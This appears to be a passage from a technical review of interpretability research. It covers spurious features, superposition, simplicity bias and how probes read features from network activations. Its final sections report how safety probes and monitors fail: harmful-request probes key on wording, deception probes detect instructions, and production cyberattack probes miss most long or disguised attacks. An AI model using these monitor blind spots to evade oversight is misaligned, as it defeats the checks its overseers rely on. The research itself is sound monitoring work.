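On Waterbirds, the recovered accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the frozen activations and the type of bird. If the two types are equally common and the new classifier errs at most 7.1% of the time, at most 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the type can remain, so the activations carry at least 0.63 of the possible 1 bit. The original network had this information in its second-to-last layer while it was misclassifying a quarter of its worst group.

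A second experiment supports the same conclusion without any retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched images, and it scored 38.4% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, then asked whether training methods designed to resist spurious features produce better representations. The leading method minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 90.6%. After last-layer retraining, the ordinary network reached 91.1% and the specially trained one 90%. Across all the datasets, the special methods kept an advantage of at most one or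 two points after this retraining, so most of their benefit had come from a better last layer.

### Present, but learned from what?

Recovery shows that the core feature is present, but not whether the network learned it from the biased data. Several explanations of the method's success are relevant to that question.

Hill and colleagues tested a two-part explanation for why retraining reportedly helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set, and their results supported neither part. The first part was that training causes neural collapse, pulling each class towards an average dominated by the majority group, and that retraining helps because unseen examples have not collapsed. They did not find this collapse. If they had, the case for learned core features would be weaker, since the differences that retraining exploits might be present in new images only because the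 network had never fitted them. The second part was that retraining finds the dividing line with the widest margin between classes, but the retrained layer was still far from that line after ten times the usual number of steps.

The balance of the data did explain the gains. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both stages, and retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out set was more balanced than the training set. The earlier report had used a weakened baseline in some cases and a better-balanced held-out set in others. The inference still holds, because balanced data changes which activations the last layer relies on but can't add a feature to frozen activations. Hill and colleagues say that the method presupposes a network that has learned both core and spurious features.

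Pretraining is a much more serious rival explanation. The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs that includes many birds. Izmailov and colleagues took an ImageNet-trained network, froze its layers without training them on Waterbirds, and fitted only a last layer on balanced data. It scored 88.2% on the worst group, against 92.9% with Waterbirds training. A larger network scored 94% without that training and 94.3% with it. So most of what retraining recovers on Waterbirds was there before the biased training began, and the benchmark provides very little evidence about what networks learn from biased data. It does still show that biased training failed to erase the feature.

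Training on the task contributed more for satellite images and chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. On both, it improved the recovered accuracy of every network Izmailov and colleagues tried.

For the cleanest test, Kirichenko and colleagues skipped pretraining and trained networks from random weights on images with two halves. The top half, the spurious feature, was a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart. The bottom half, the core feature, was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. When the halves agreed in every training image, the networks relied entirely on the top and scored 0% on images where the halves disagreed. Yet a new last layer could distinguish 7s from 9s with 99% accuracy.

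As a control, they also trained networks on the top digit alone, so that nothing in training rewarded using the bottom half, and then fitted a last layer to classify the bottom half. It scored 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothes and 61.4% for vehicles. When the halves agreed in every training image, only the digit network clearly beat its control. For clothes and vehicles, the "recovered" core feature was no better than what a network picks up by accident, which for vehicles is not far above guessing. When even 1% of the training images broke the pattern, recovery beat the control on all three datasets.

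Whether the inference holds therefore depends on the data. Networks do seem to learn core features from biased data when the data contain some exceptions to the bias. Without exceptions, a feature may still be readable because filters built for one kind of shape happen to respond to another, much as layer one of the two-property example keeps *a* even though it isn't needed. Either explanation is fine for a developer who only wants to know whether the information is present, but one who is relying on training to put it there should look for exceptions in the data.

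### Where recovery falls short

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to a harder case, medical photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch stuck to the skin beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches into malignant images to fill this missing group in the held-out and test data.

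| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The worst group's accuracy rose by over 20 points, which is a success by the usual measure. But the network now misclassifies 22% of benign lesions without patches as malignant, up from 6%. Average accuracy across the two patch-free groups rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Most of the change could come from the network becoming more likely to call any lesion malignant, as would be expected after moving from mostly benign training data to a balanced set. On Waterbirds, by contrast, Le and colleagues found that both mismatched groups improved.

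After retraining, accuracy is still higher with a patch than without one for both kinds of lesion. One possible reason is that pasted patches look different from real ones, so the network can infer the answer from the patch itself.

Le and colleagues then examined individual units with maps that highlight the parts of an image a unit responds to. Some units responded only to the lesion, and others only to the patch or the edges of the picture. A third group responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining can turn such a unit up or down, but it can't separate the unit's two signals. This evidence comes from a handful of examples in one dataset, and Le and colleagues warn that the maps may be inaccurate.

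*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) traces much of this mixing to a step at the end of many image networks that averages each unit's response over all positions in the picture. A unit that responds 0, 0, 0 and 8 at four positions, because of a patch in one corner, gets the same average as one that responds 2 everywhere. Just before the averaging, the lesion and the patch are still in different places. The paper proposes replacing the plain average with a weighted one and retraining the weights together with the last layer.

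If the last layer has mixed or dropped some information, earlier layers may still hold it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) selected the new classifier's inputs from the activations of every layer. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset, but fell from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The HAM10000 gain is about the size of the variation between runs, and most of the selected activations came from late layers.

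The evidence that networks discard useful attributes on the way to the output is weak. By the data processing inequality, earlier layers hold at least as much information as the later ones computed from them. But a gain from using earlier layers needn't mean that the last layer had lost information, because the feature may have been easier to read earlier. The 30% of cases that the classifier still gets wrong in the worst HAM10000 group needn't reflect lost information either, since a linear classifier also fails on a quarter of the cases in layer two of the two-property example, where no information is missing.

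## Why some features are represented more strongly than others

In layer one of the two-property example, *a* and *b* are equally easy to read, but a plot of the activations would mostly show *b* because it moves them three times as far as *a*. Trained networks have similar and often larger imbalances, and they compute some of the weak features without error.

### Strength as a share of the variance

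To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, researchers fit a linear rule that predicts the activations from the feature's value. The feature's variance share is

share = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance)

In layer one, the best prediction from *a* alone is (0, *a*). This leaves 9 of the total variance of 10 unexplained, so *a* explains 10% of the variance.

Reading a feature out of a layer means predicting the feature from the activations, not the activations from the feature. This is why *a* can be perfectly readable despite its small share, though noise would destroy it before it destroyed *b*.

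### When a layer runs out of dimensions

One possible reason for a weak or missing feature is lack of room. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very simple network in which features compete for it. The input is a list of features, x₁, x₂ and so on. Each is zero with some fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

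h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + bias)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the feature vector of one feature. Training minimises a weighted loss,

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and examples, where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* costs.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, and their vectors formed a pentagon. The last two arrangements are superposition. The final ReLU makes them possible. Without it, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

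The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. In this example, each feature is 0 or 1, independently of the other, and both have importance 1. The network could store only the first feature, as h = x₁. It would then restore x₁ exactly, but the best it could do for x₂ is always output the average value. Or it could store both, as h = x₁ − x₂, and restore them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, h is 1 and the outputs are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is present, h is −1 and the outputs are correctly 0 and 1. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and both outputs are 0.

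| | Average loss if each feature is present half the time | Average loss if each is present a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Store both in opposite directions | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each independently present with probability *p*. Dropping one gives an expected error of *p*(1 − *p*), while storing both in that dimension gives 2*p*². Storing both is better when *p* is below a third, because rare features are seldom present together. If the features differ in importance, then at *p* = 0.1 the second is worth storing only if it is more than an eighth as important as the first.

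Elhage and colleagues trained networks on their original features, which range from 0 to 1, across a grid of importances and sparsities. As importance and sparsity varied, the networks switched abruptly between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

Importance here means how much a feature matters to the training loss. A fracture can matter enormously to a patient and have almost no effect on the loss. Sharing a dimension between features can also cause errors that average accuracy would hide. If a network stored two rare injuries in opposite directions, it would handle either one alone, but in a patient with both, the two would cancel out and the network would detect neither.

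It is unclear how much of this applies to real networks, as Elhage and colleagues say. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes the toy model as a setting designed to encourage superposition. Single neurons can also respond to several unrelated features for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work in which noise or certain training penalties had this effect.

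### Easy features that displace better ones

Unlike the toy network, which is given its features directly, a real network has to compute them from pixels or words, and some take much more computation than others. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) describes simplicity bias as a well-documented tendency of networks to favour simple functions over complex ones. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that the literature uses several definitions of simplicity that are not equivalent. Experiments can avoid most of this problem by comparing two features, one of which is simpler than the other by almost any definition.

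Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and used them to train two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Even before training, a linear decoder could recover all three features from the upper layers better than chance. Colour was the easiest to recover, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on images in which either of two features was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In AlexNet, shape became harder to decode from two layers than it had been before training, although it predicted the label perfectly.

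In that experiment, relying on the easier feature did not reduce accuracy, but in another it did. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first half determined an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The second half determined a hard feature, which requires an exclusive-or, an operation that is true when exactly one of two things is true. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. Even when the easy feature matched it only 80% of the time, a small five-layer network relied more on the easy one.

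The hard feature was then difficult to decode from the last hidden layer, even with nonlinear decoders. But the decoders could recover individual inputs from its half of the list with around 80% accuracy, so the network had kept many of the inputs to the hard feature without combining them.

These networks trained on just 256 examples, which could matter under a theory by Marty and colleagues that treats learning as compression. In this theory, the best rule is the one that minimizes the total bits needed to describe the rule itself and the labels it gets wrong. A rule that is right 80% of the time leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and one that is right 90% of the time leaves about 0.47. The better rule therefore saves about a quarter of a bit per example, or 65 bits over 256 examples. If it took 100 more bits to describe (a number invented for illustration), it would need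 about 400 examples to make up the difference. The theory therefore predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data increases, and Marty and colleagues found that networks followed the predicted sequence on a partly synthetic benchmark.

More data can't help a network learn a hard feature if an easy one is always right, because learning the hard one then brings no benefit. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues on two-part images like those described earlier, with a digit in one half and a car or truck in the other. Again, the networks relied entirely on the digit, and larger networks, ensembles and several changes to the training method made no difference.

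### Easy and hard features that a network needs equally

A network that can do its task with one feature need not compute the other, but an imbalance can persist even when it must output both. The network described earlier, in which a simple property had a share of over 50% and a complicated one about 5%, comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). It had four layers and took 32 binary inputs. One output had to copy a single input, and the other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. This second feature, called parity, is hard because even three of the four inputs give no information about the answer.

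Learning order explains part of the gap between how strongly the network represented the easy feature and the hard one. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's share of the representation kept growing long afterward, and it grew fastest while the network was improving on the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

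The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in many ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of *x* and *y*" from the parts "*x* or *y*" and "both", or from the parts "*x* without *y*" and "*y* without *x*". Some of the variance then comes from the parts, and a regression on the finished feature doesn't capture it. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement using all 16 patterns of the four inputs instead of their parity. This change alone left a large gap, but combining it with training on the hard feature first removed the gap.

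"Bias" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the result, since some of the missing 45 points reflect a real difference in how the two features have to be computed. But this doesn't help a researcher looking for the hard feature, who rarely knows in advance which parts to include.

How common a feature is also affects its share. In another experiment, the network learned two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rarer features had smaller shares. This is partly because a yes-or-no property has variance 0.25 if it is present half the time and 0.09 if present a tenth of the time, so the rarer one would have a smaller share even if both feature vectors were equally long. According to Lampinen and colleagues, another cause is that common features drive more weight updates, so the network learns them earlier.

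The researchers found related effects in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Features usually had larger shares near the output if they were simpler, had more possible values, or had to be reported earlier in the transformer's answer. In image networks without residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, colour had the largest share.

There were exceptions, so simplicity does not reliably predict which feature will be strongest in a particular network. ResNets, which do have residual connections, gave shape the largest share in images of single objects, even though they still learned colour first. Small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units, and the widely used Adam optimiser could even slightly favour the hard feature.

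### How strengths grow during training

In networks without nonlinear functions, researchers can calculate how strengths develop. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved the case of a hidden layer followed by an output layer that always adapts fully to it. Let *v* be the variance that a feature contributes to the hidden layer, and let *v*ᵢₙ and *v*ₒᵤₜ be what it contributes to the inputs and to the right answers. Then

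growth rate of *v* = 2*g* · *v* · *v*ᵢₙ · *v*ₒᵤₜ / (1 + *g*·*v*)²

where *g* is a constant. The rate is zero if the right answers don't depend on the feature. Otherwise the growth feeds on itself at first, since *v* appears on top, so a feature with a head start pulls further ahead. Later the denominator slows it down. It follows that after long training the ratio between two features' variances approaches the square root of the ratio between their values of *v*ᵢₙ·*v*ₒᵤₜ. If the answers depend equally on two features and one has nine times the variance of the other in the input, it ends up with three times the variance in the hidden layer.

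The same rule determines whether a feature gets a consistent direction. Suppose the inputs are red or blue squares and circles. The step from circle to square may point one way among red shapes and another way among blue ones. The difference comes from an interaction between shape and colour, which acts like a third feature. If *r* is the interaction's variance divided by the variance of shape, the cosine of the angle between the two steps is

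alignment = (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

If the right answers list shape and colour separately, the interaction contributes nothing to them, so *r* falls to zero and the two steps become parallel. If the interaction is as strong as shape in the inputs and a quarter as strong in the answers, *r* approaches √(1 × ¼) = ½ and the alignment approaches ⅓. In a network with nine hidden layers, the alignment in the last hidden layer would be about 0.55. Depth improves the alignment there because the answers are better aligned than the inputs.

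When training starts from very small weights, the alignment can stay close to 1 for a long time before settling at its final value, so a direction that looks stable during training may still change. Yang and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, common nonlinear functions can only weaken a positive alignment or leave it unchanged. They checked this in Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by removing one nonlinear step just before the activations they measured. The alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tested, such as English to Spanish. This is encouraging because the prediction held in a model that breaks most of the theory's assumptions, but the check tested only one of the theory's predictions.

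The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimiser. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), deep linear networks trained with gradient descent learn components of the data one at a time, strongest first. With spectral gradient descent, which the paper uses to analyse the newer optimiser Muon, the network finishes learning the weaker components first. The paper warns that without the usual order, a network may rely more on spurious features.

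Spurious features can slow down the learning of core ones, and Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) calculated by how much in *Complexity Matters*. In one of their tasks, the core feature was the parity of ten inputs, and the spurious feature was the parity of four others, which matched the core feature 90% of the time. The network learned the spurious feature first, and at that stage gave 90% probability to the answer that feature suggested. Its error was 0.1 on 90% of the examples and 0.9 on the rest, for an average of 0.18. Without a spurious feature, the average error at that stage would have been 0.5. The size of the weight updates is proportional to the error, so the updates towards the core feature were only 36% (0.18/0.5) as large as they would have been without the spurious feature. If the two features had matched 99% of the time, the updates would have been 4% as large.

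Even at 99%, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but it had unlimited new examples. With limited data, slower learning was associated with worse results. Spurious features almost as complex as the core one also slowed learning, so simple shortcuts aren't the only problem.

Qiu and colleagues also found that the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one if the correlation was strong. Mostly separate groups of neurons handled the two features, so retraining the last layer may work so well because it can reduce one group's influence. But the two features were designed to depend on different inputs. In the medical networks described earlier, single units responded both to a lesion and to the patch beside it, so separate neurons don't always handle the features in real data.

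### What high-variance methods miss

Many tools for studying networks mainly capture whatever varies most. Principal component analysis, for instance, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often keep only the first two components so they can plot the data. In layer one of the two-property example, the first component is the 3*b* axis, so a one-component summary would keep 90% of the variance and lose *a* completely.

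The same thing happened in the network that learned an easy feature (a copied input) and a hard one (a parity). Lampinen and colleagues could recover the easy feature perfectly from two components, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they trained networks on more easy features, the hard one appeared in even later components.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in a similar way. Representational similarity analysis measures how far apart each pair of inputs is in one network and checks whether the same pairs are far apart in another. Hermann and Lampinen found that a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature was very similar to one trained on the easy feature alone. In the later experiments, two networks that computed the same hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. High similarity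 is therefore weak evidence that two networks share a particular feature.

Lampinen and colleagues report that even the units that carried information about the hard feature usually responded more to the easy one, so a researcher who examined units one by one and sorted them by their strongest response would assign most of them to the wrong feature. Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness, because they are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which they reduce most by reproducing high-variance features.

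The imbalance also affects what later networks learn. The 2024 experiments included training new classifiers on the finished representations, with labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A developer who builds on an existing model can therefore inherit its imbalance even if the model computes every relevant feature correctly.

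The strong features are still important. Lampinen and colleagues checked that both features affected the output in the way their measurements implied. A method that finds only the easy feature has found a real one, but that is no reason to conclude that there are no others.

### From small networks to large ones

Most of these results come from small networks trained on synthetic data, where researchers can list every feature and control how often it occurs. There is less evidence from larger models. In a 2024 study of ResNets trained on ImageNet, cited by Lampinen and colleagues, Fel and colleagues found that simpler features tended to appear earlier in training and to matter more for the networks' decisions, though complex ones still contributed.

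Research on language models also offers some support. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how networks change during training, reviews evidence that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. Early in training, for example, language models develop a part that predicts each word from the one before it. The paper reports that this pattern holds across model sizes and architectures. It also raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and that simple patterns are learned early because they happen to be frequent. The difference matters for a rare but simple symptom, which only a bias towards simplicity would favour.

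The warning that how strongly a network represents a feature may not match the feature's importance carries over best to other networks. The numbers don't carry over, and even the ranking of features changed with the architecture and the optimiser. Lampinen and colleagues could correct for the imbalance only because they knew exactly which features their networks computed, and nobody has such a list for a large language model. A developer worried about one feature can avoid some of the difficulty by testing for it directly, even if it explains little of the variance.

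## Whether a feature can be read out: probes

A developer can test directly for a particular feature by fitting a probe to the network's activations. Last-layer retraining was a test of this kind, since it fitted a linear classifier to frozen activations. Probes take little compute, and some companies now run them in deployed products. But a probe can score well without detecting the intended feature, and it can fail even when the feature is there.

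### How to fit a probe

The usual procedure has five steps. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) give a good example of the first four in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They looked for a difference between true and false statements in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 32 layers.

1. Collect examples and label them. One of their datasets consists of statements like "The city of Paris is in France", each marked true or false.
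2. Run the examples through the network without changing its weights, and record the activations at a chosen layer and position. They recorded the 4,096 numbers at the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole statement.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Theirs was linear. It subtracts the average activations from the recorded ones, multiplies each result by a weight, adds everything up and converts the sum into a probability. The list of weights is a candidate feature direction.
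4. Test the classifier on examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. Compare the score with baselines, such as the score of the same probe on an untrained network.

Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1, a useless one scores 0.5, and one that gets every pair the wrong way round scores 0. On plain statements about cities, their probes were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards.

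### Why the answer depends on the probe

Layer two of the two-property example stores 3*b* + *a*, so *a* is −1, +1, −1 and +1 as the value rises through −4, −2, 2 and 4. Suppose a researcher fits a logistic probe, the ordinary linear kind described above. Reversing the sign of the layer's value also reverses *a*, so the best fit puts its dividing line at zero. The probe then gets −4 and 4 right and −2 and 2 wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, although a threshold at −3 would get 75%. A probe with three hidden units recovers *a* exactly. If *h* is the layer's value, then

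*a* = ReLU(*h* + 5) − 1.5·ReLU(*h* + 2) + 1.5·ReLU(*h* − 2) − 2

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build this dependence into the definition of information. They start with a set V of predictors that the observer may use. The remaining uncertainty about a property A, given a representation Z, is the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct value of A) that predictors in V can approach. Writing this as H_V(A | Z), and H_V(A) for the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing, they define usable information as

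I_V(Z → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | Z)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much lower:

| Probes allowed | Bits about *a* in layer one | Bits about *a* in layer two | Bits about *a* in layer three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| One threshold, with a probability on each side | 1 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Network with three hidden units | 1 | 1 | 0 |

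Usable information can also grow as a network processes its input. If another layer applied the formula above to layer two and stored the result, the information usable by a logistic probe would rise from 0.07 bits to 1 bit. The mutual information would stay at 1 bit, because processing can't increase it (the data processing inequality). Usable information can increase because a logistic probe can't do the extra layer's computation itself. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds nothing to the mutual information with the sender's plans, but it makes the plans much easier to predict.

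Something similar seems to happen in Llama. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became linearly readable at much later layers than the truth of simple facts about cities. The input already contains the numbers that determine whether the sum is correct, but the model needs several layers to work out the answer.

A very flexible probe could add the numbers itself. Its success would show that the activations encode the numbers, but not that the model has added them. Researchers therefore need a way to tell how much of the computation the probe is doing.

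### Controls on the probe

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. A network's activations often reveal which word it is processing, so a flexible probe could simply memorise each word's usual part of speech. To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang created a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

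| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's extra 0.1 points on the real task are weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe could memorise tags that had nothing to do with grammar. High selectivity makes memorisation a much less likely explanation of a good score. But restricting the probe can lower its score on harder tasks. When the task was to find which word each word in a sentence grammatically depends on, a simple probe scored 89.0% and one with a hidden layer scored 92.3%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simple probe could not access some of this grammatical information.

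*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the control's assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its proposed method scored 74.48% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. Random tags depend only on the word, so a representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task easier. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe.

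High selectivity also doesn't establish that a representation encodes the target property. The representation could equally encode another property that correlates with the labels, because random tags break the link with both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore overinterprets high selectivity when it takes it to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Ruling out a particular alternative requires a control designed for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at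 the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so position can't account for all of their success.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaced accuracy with a measure of how difficult it is for a probe to learn the labels from the activations. In its setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends a small first batch uncompressed. Both of them then train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, which takes −log₂ p(correct label) bits per label. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process with the next batch. The fewer examples the probe needs to learn the pattern, the fewer bits Alice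 sends in total.

Description length correctly separated real labels from random ones in one case where accuracy was misleading. On ELMo's word layer, which ignores context, a flexible probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Sending the real tags took 173 kilobits and the random ones 302, compared with about 5,100 for either without compression. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten. A short description shows that a probe's score doesn't depend on laborious memorisation. The score could still come from an easy pattern that merely accompanies the labels, because such a pattern would compress them just as well.

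Comparing a trained network with an untrained one tests whether training contributed to a probe's result. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word layer with random ones, a probe still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. A high score alone is therefore not evidence that training taught ELMo grammar. Description length showed a clearer difference, at 294 kilobits for the random network and 192 for the trained one. Hewitt and Liang warn that similar accuracy doesn't mean training had no effect. In their tests, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network. The probe on the trained layer seems to have relied less on word identity.

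### What a good score supports

With these controls in place, a good score on held-out data shows that the activations contain information that predicts the label in similar data, but not what that information is or whether the network uses it.

Layer one of the two-property example stores (3*b*, *a*), so *a* is perfectly readable. But suppose *a* and *b* agree in every labelled example. A logistic probe for *a*, trained from zero by gradient descent, then weights the two stored numbers 3 to 1, so its score is proportional to 9*b* + *a*. It is right on every held-out example where *a* and *b* agree and wrong on every input where they differ, because it has learned to rely mainly on the stronger feature, as networks also tend to do.

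Probes for harmful requests can fail in the same way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models to distinguish one set of harmful requests from one set of ordinary ones. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out requests from the same sets. When tested on other collections, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B classified nearly every request as harmless. Its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5% on one set of harmful requests and 0.4% on another, but was 94.6% on a new set of ordinary requests.

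Three further tests suggest that the probes had detected the wording of requests rather than their harmfulness. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the original data, usually scoring above 95%. Wang and colleagues also made harmful requests innocent while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B recognised only about 21% of one such set as harmless, but 96% once a language model had paraphrased the same requests. The probes also wrongly flagged 40–80% of innocent questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

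This is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary. But the probes could have failed this badly even if the models had a stable representation of harmfulness, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. Layer one represents *a* perfectly, and a probe trained on the wrong examples still misses it. Similarly, a probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset can succeed by telling the datasets apart, without detecting harmfulness.

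A probe trained to detect truth can instead detect a feature that matches truth only on some kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. These probes probably detected whether the city and the country belong together, which makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same method worked well on both kinds of statement.

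Deception is harder still to probe for, because researchers have to decide what counts as an example. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the honest and deceptive training examples contained identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. Three of five probes scored an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out examples, and all but one scored above 0.95 on a new dataset built in the same way. On role-playing examples, where the deception was in the answer itself, the best probe scored 0.706. The paper suggests the difference in how the examples were built as one explanation for the lower score. If that is right, the probes may have detected an instruction to deceive more than deception.

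Better training data can repair some of these failures. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested deception probes on the Gemma 3 family. The probes scored above 0.96 on clean tests but were fragile when the data changed. After training on text in varied styles, they averaged 0.979–0.983 on styles absent from their training data. The models' representations therefore already contained the information the probes needed, at least for changes of style. Other kinds of change may need their own examples, and a developer can't collect examples of every situation in advance.

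### From a good ranking to a useful alarm

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the monitor checks a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1% means 10,000 false alarms. Developers therefore set the threshold high and accept that the probe will miss some cases.

It may miss a lot of them. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents, and its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set for false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1% it caught only 18.9%. (The activations came from a second model that processed the agents' transcripts afterwards, so this probe was not reading the agents' own internal states.)

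A probe's threshold may not carry over to new data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), one monitor for agents had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 positive cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Thresholds meant to give 10% gave 18.7–20.0% on the test data. The paper's preset minimum was 40 positive cases, so this result is reported as inconclusive. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that harmless model updates could also shift the false-positive rate while AUROC hardly changed.

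### Probes in deployed systems

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of probes built for real products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper compares these probes with language models prompted to do the same job. Every test set differed in some way from the training data.

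| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.05% | 13.69% | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 0.3% | 9.98% | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
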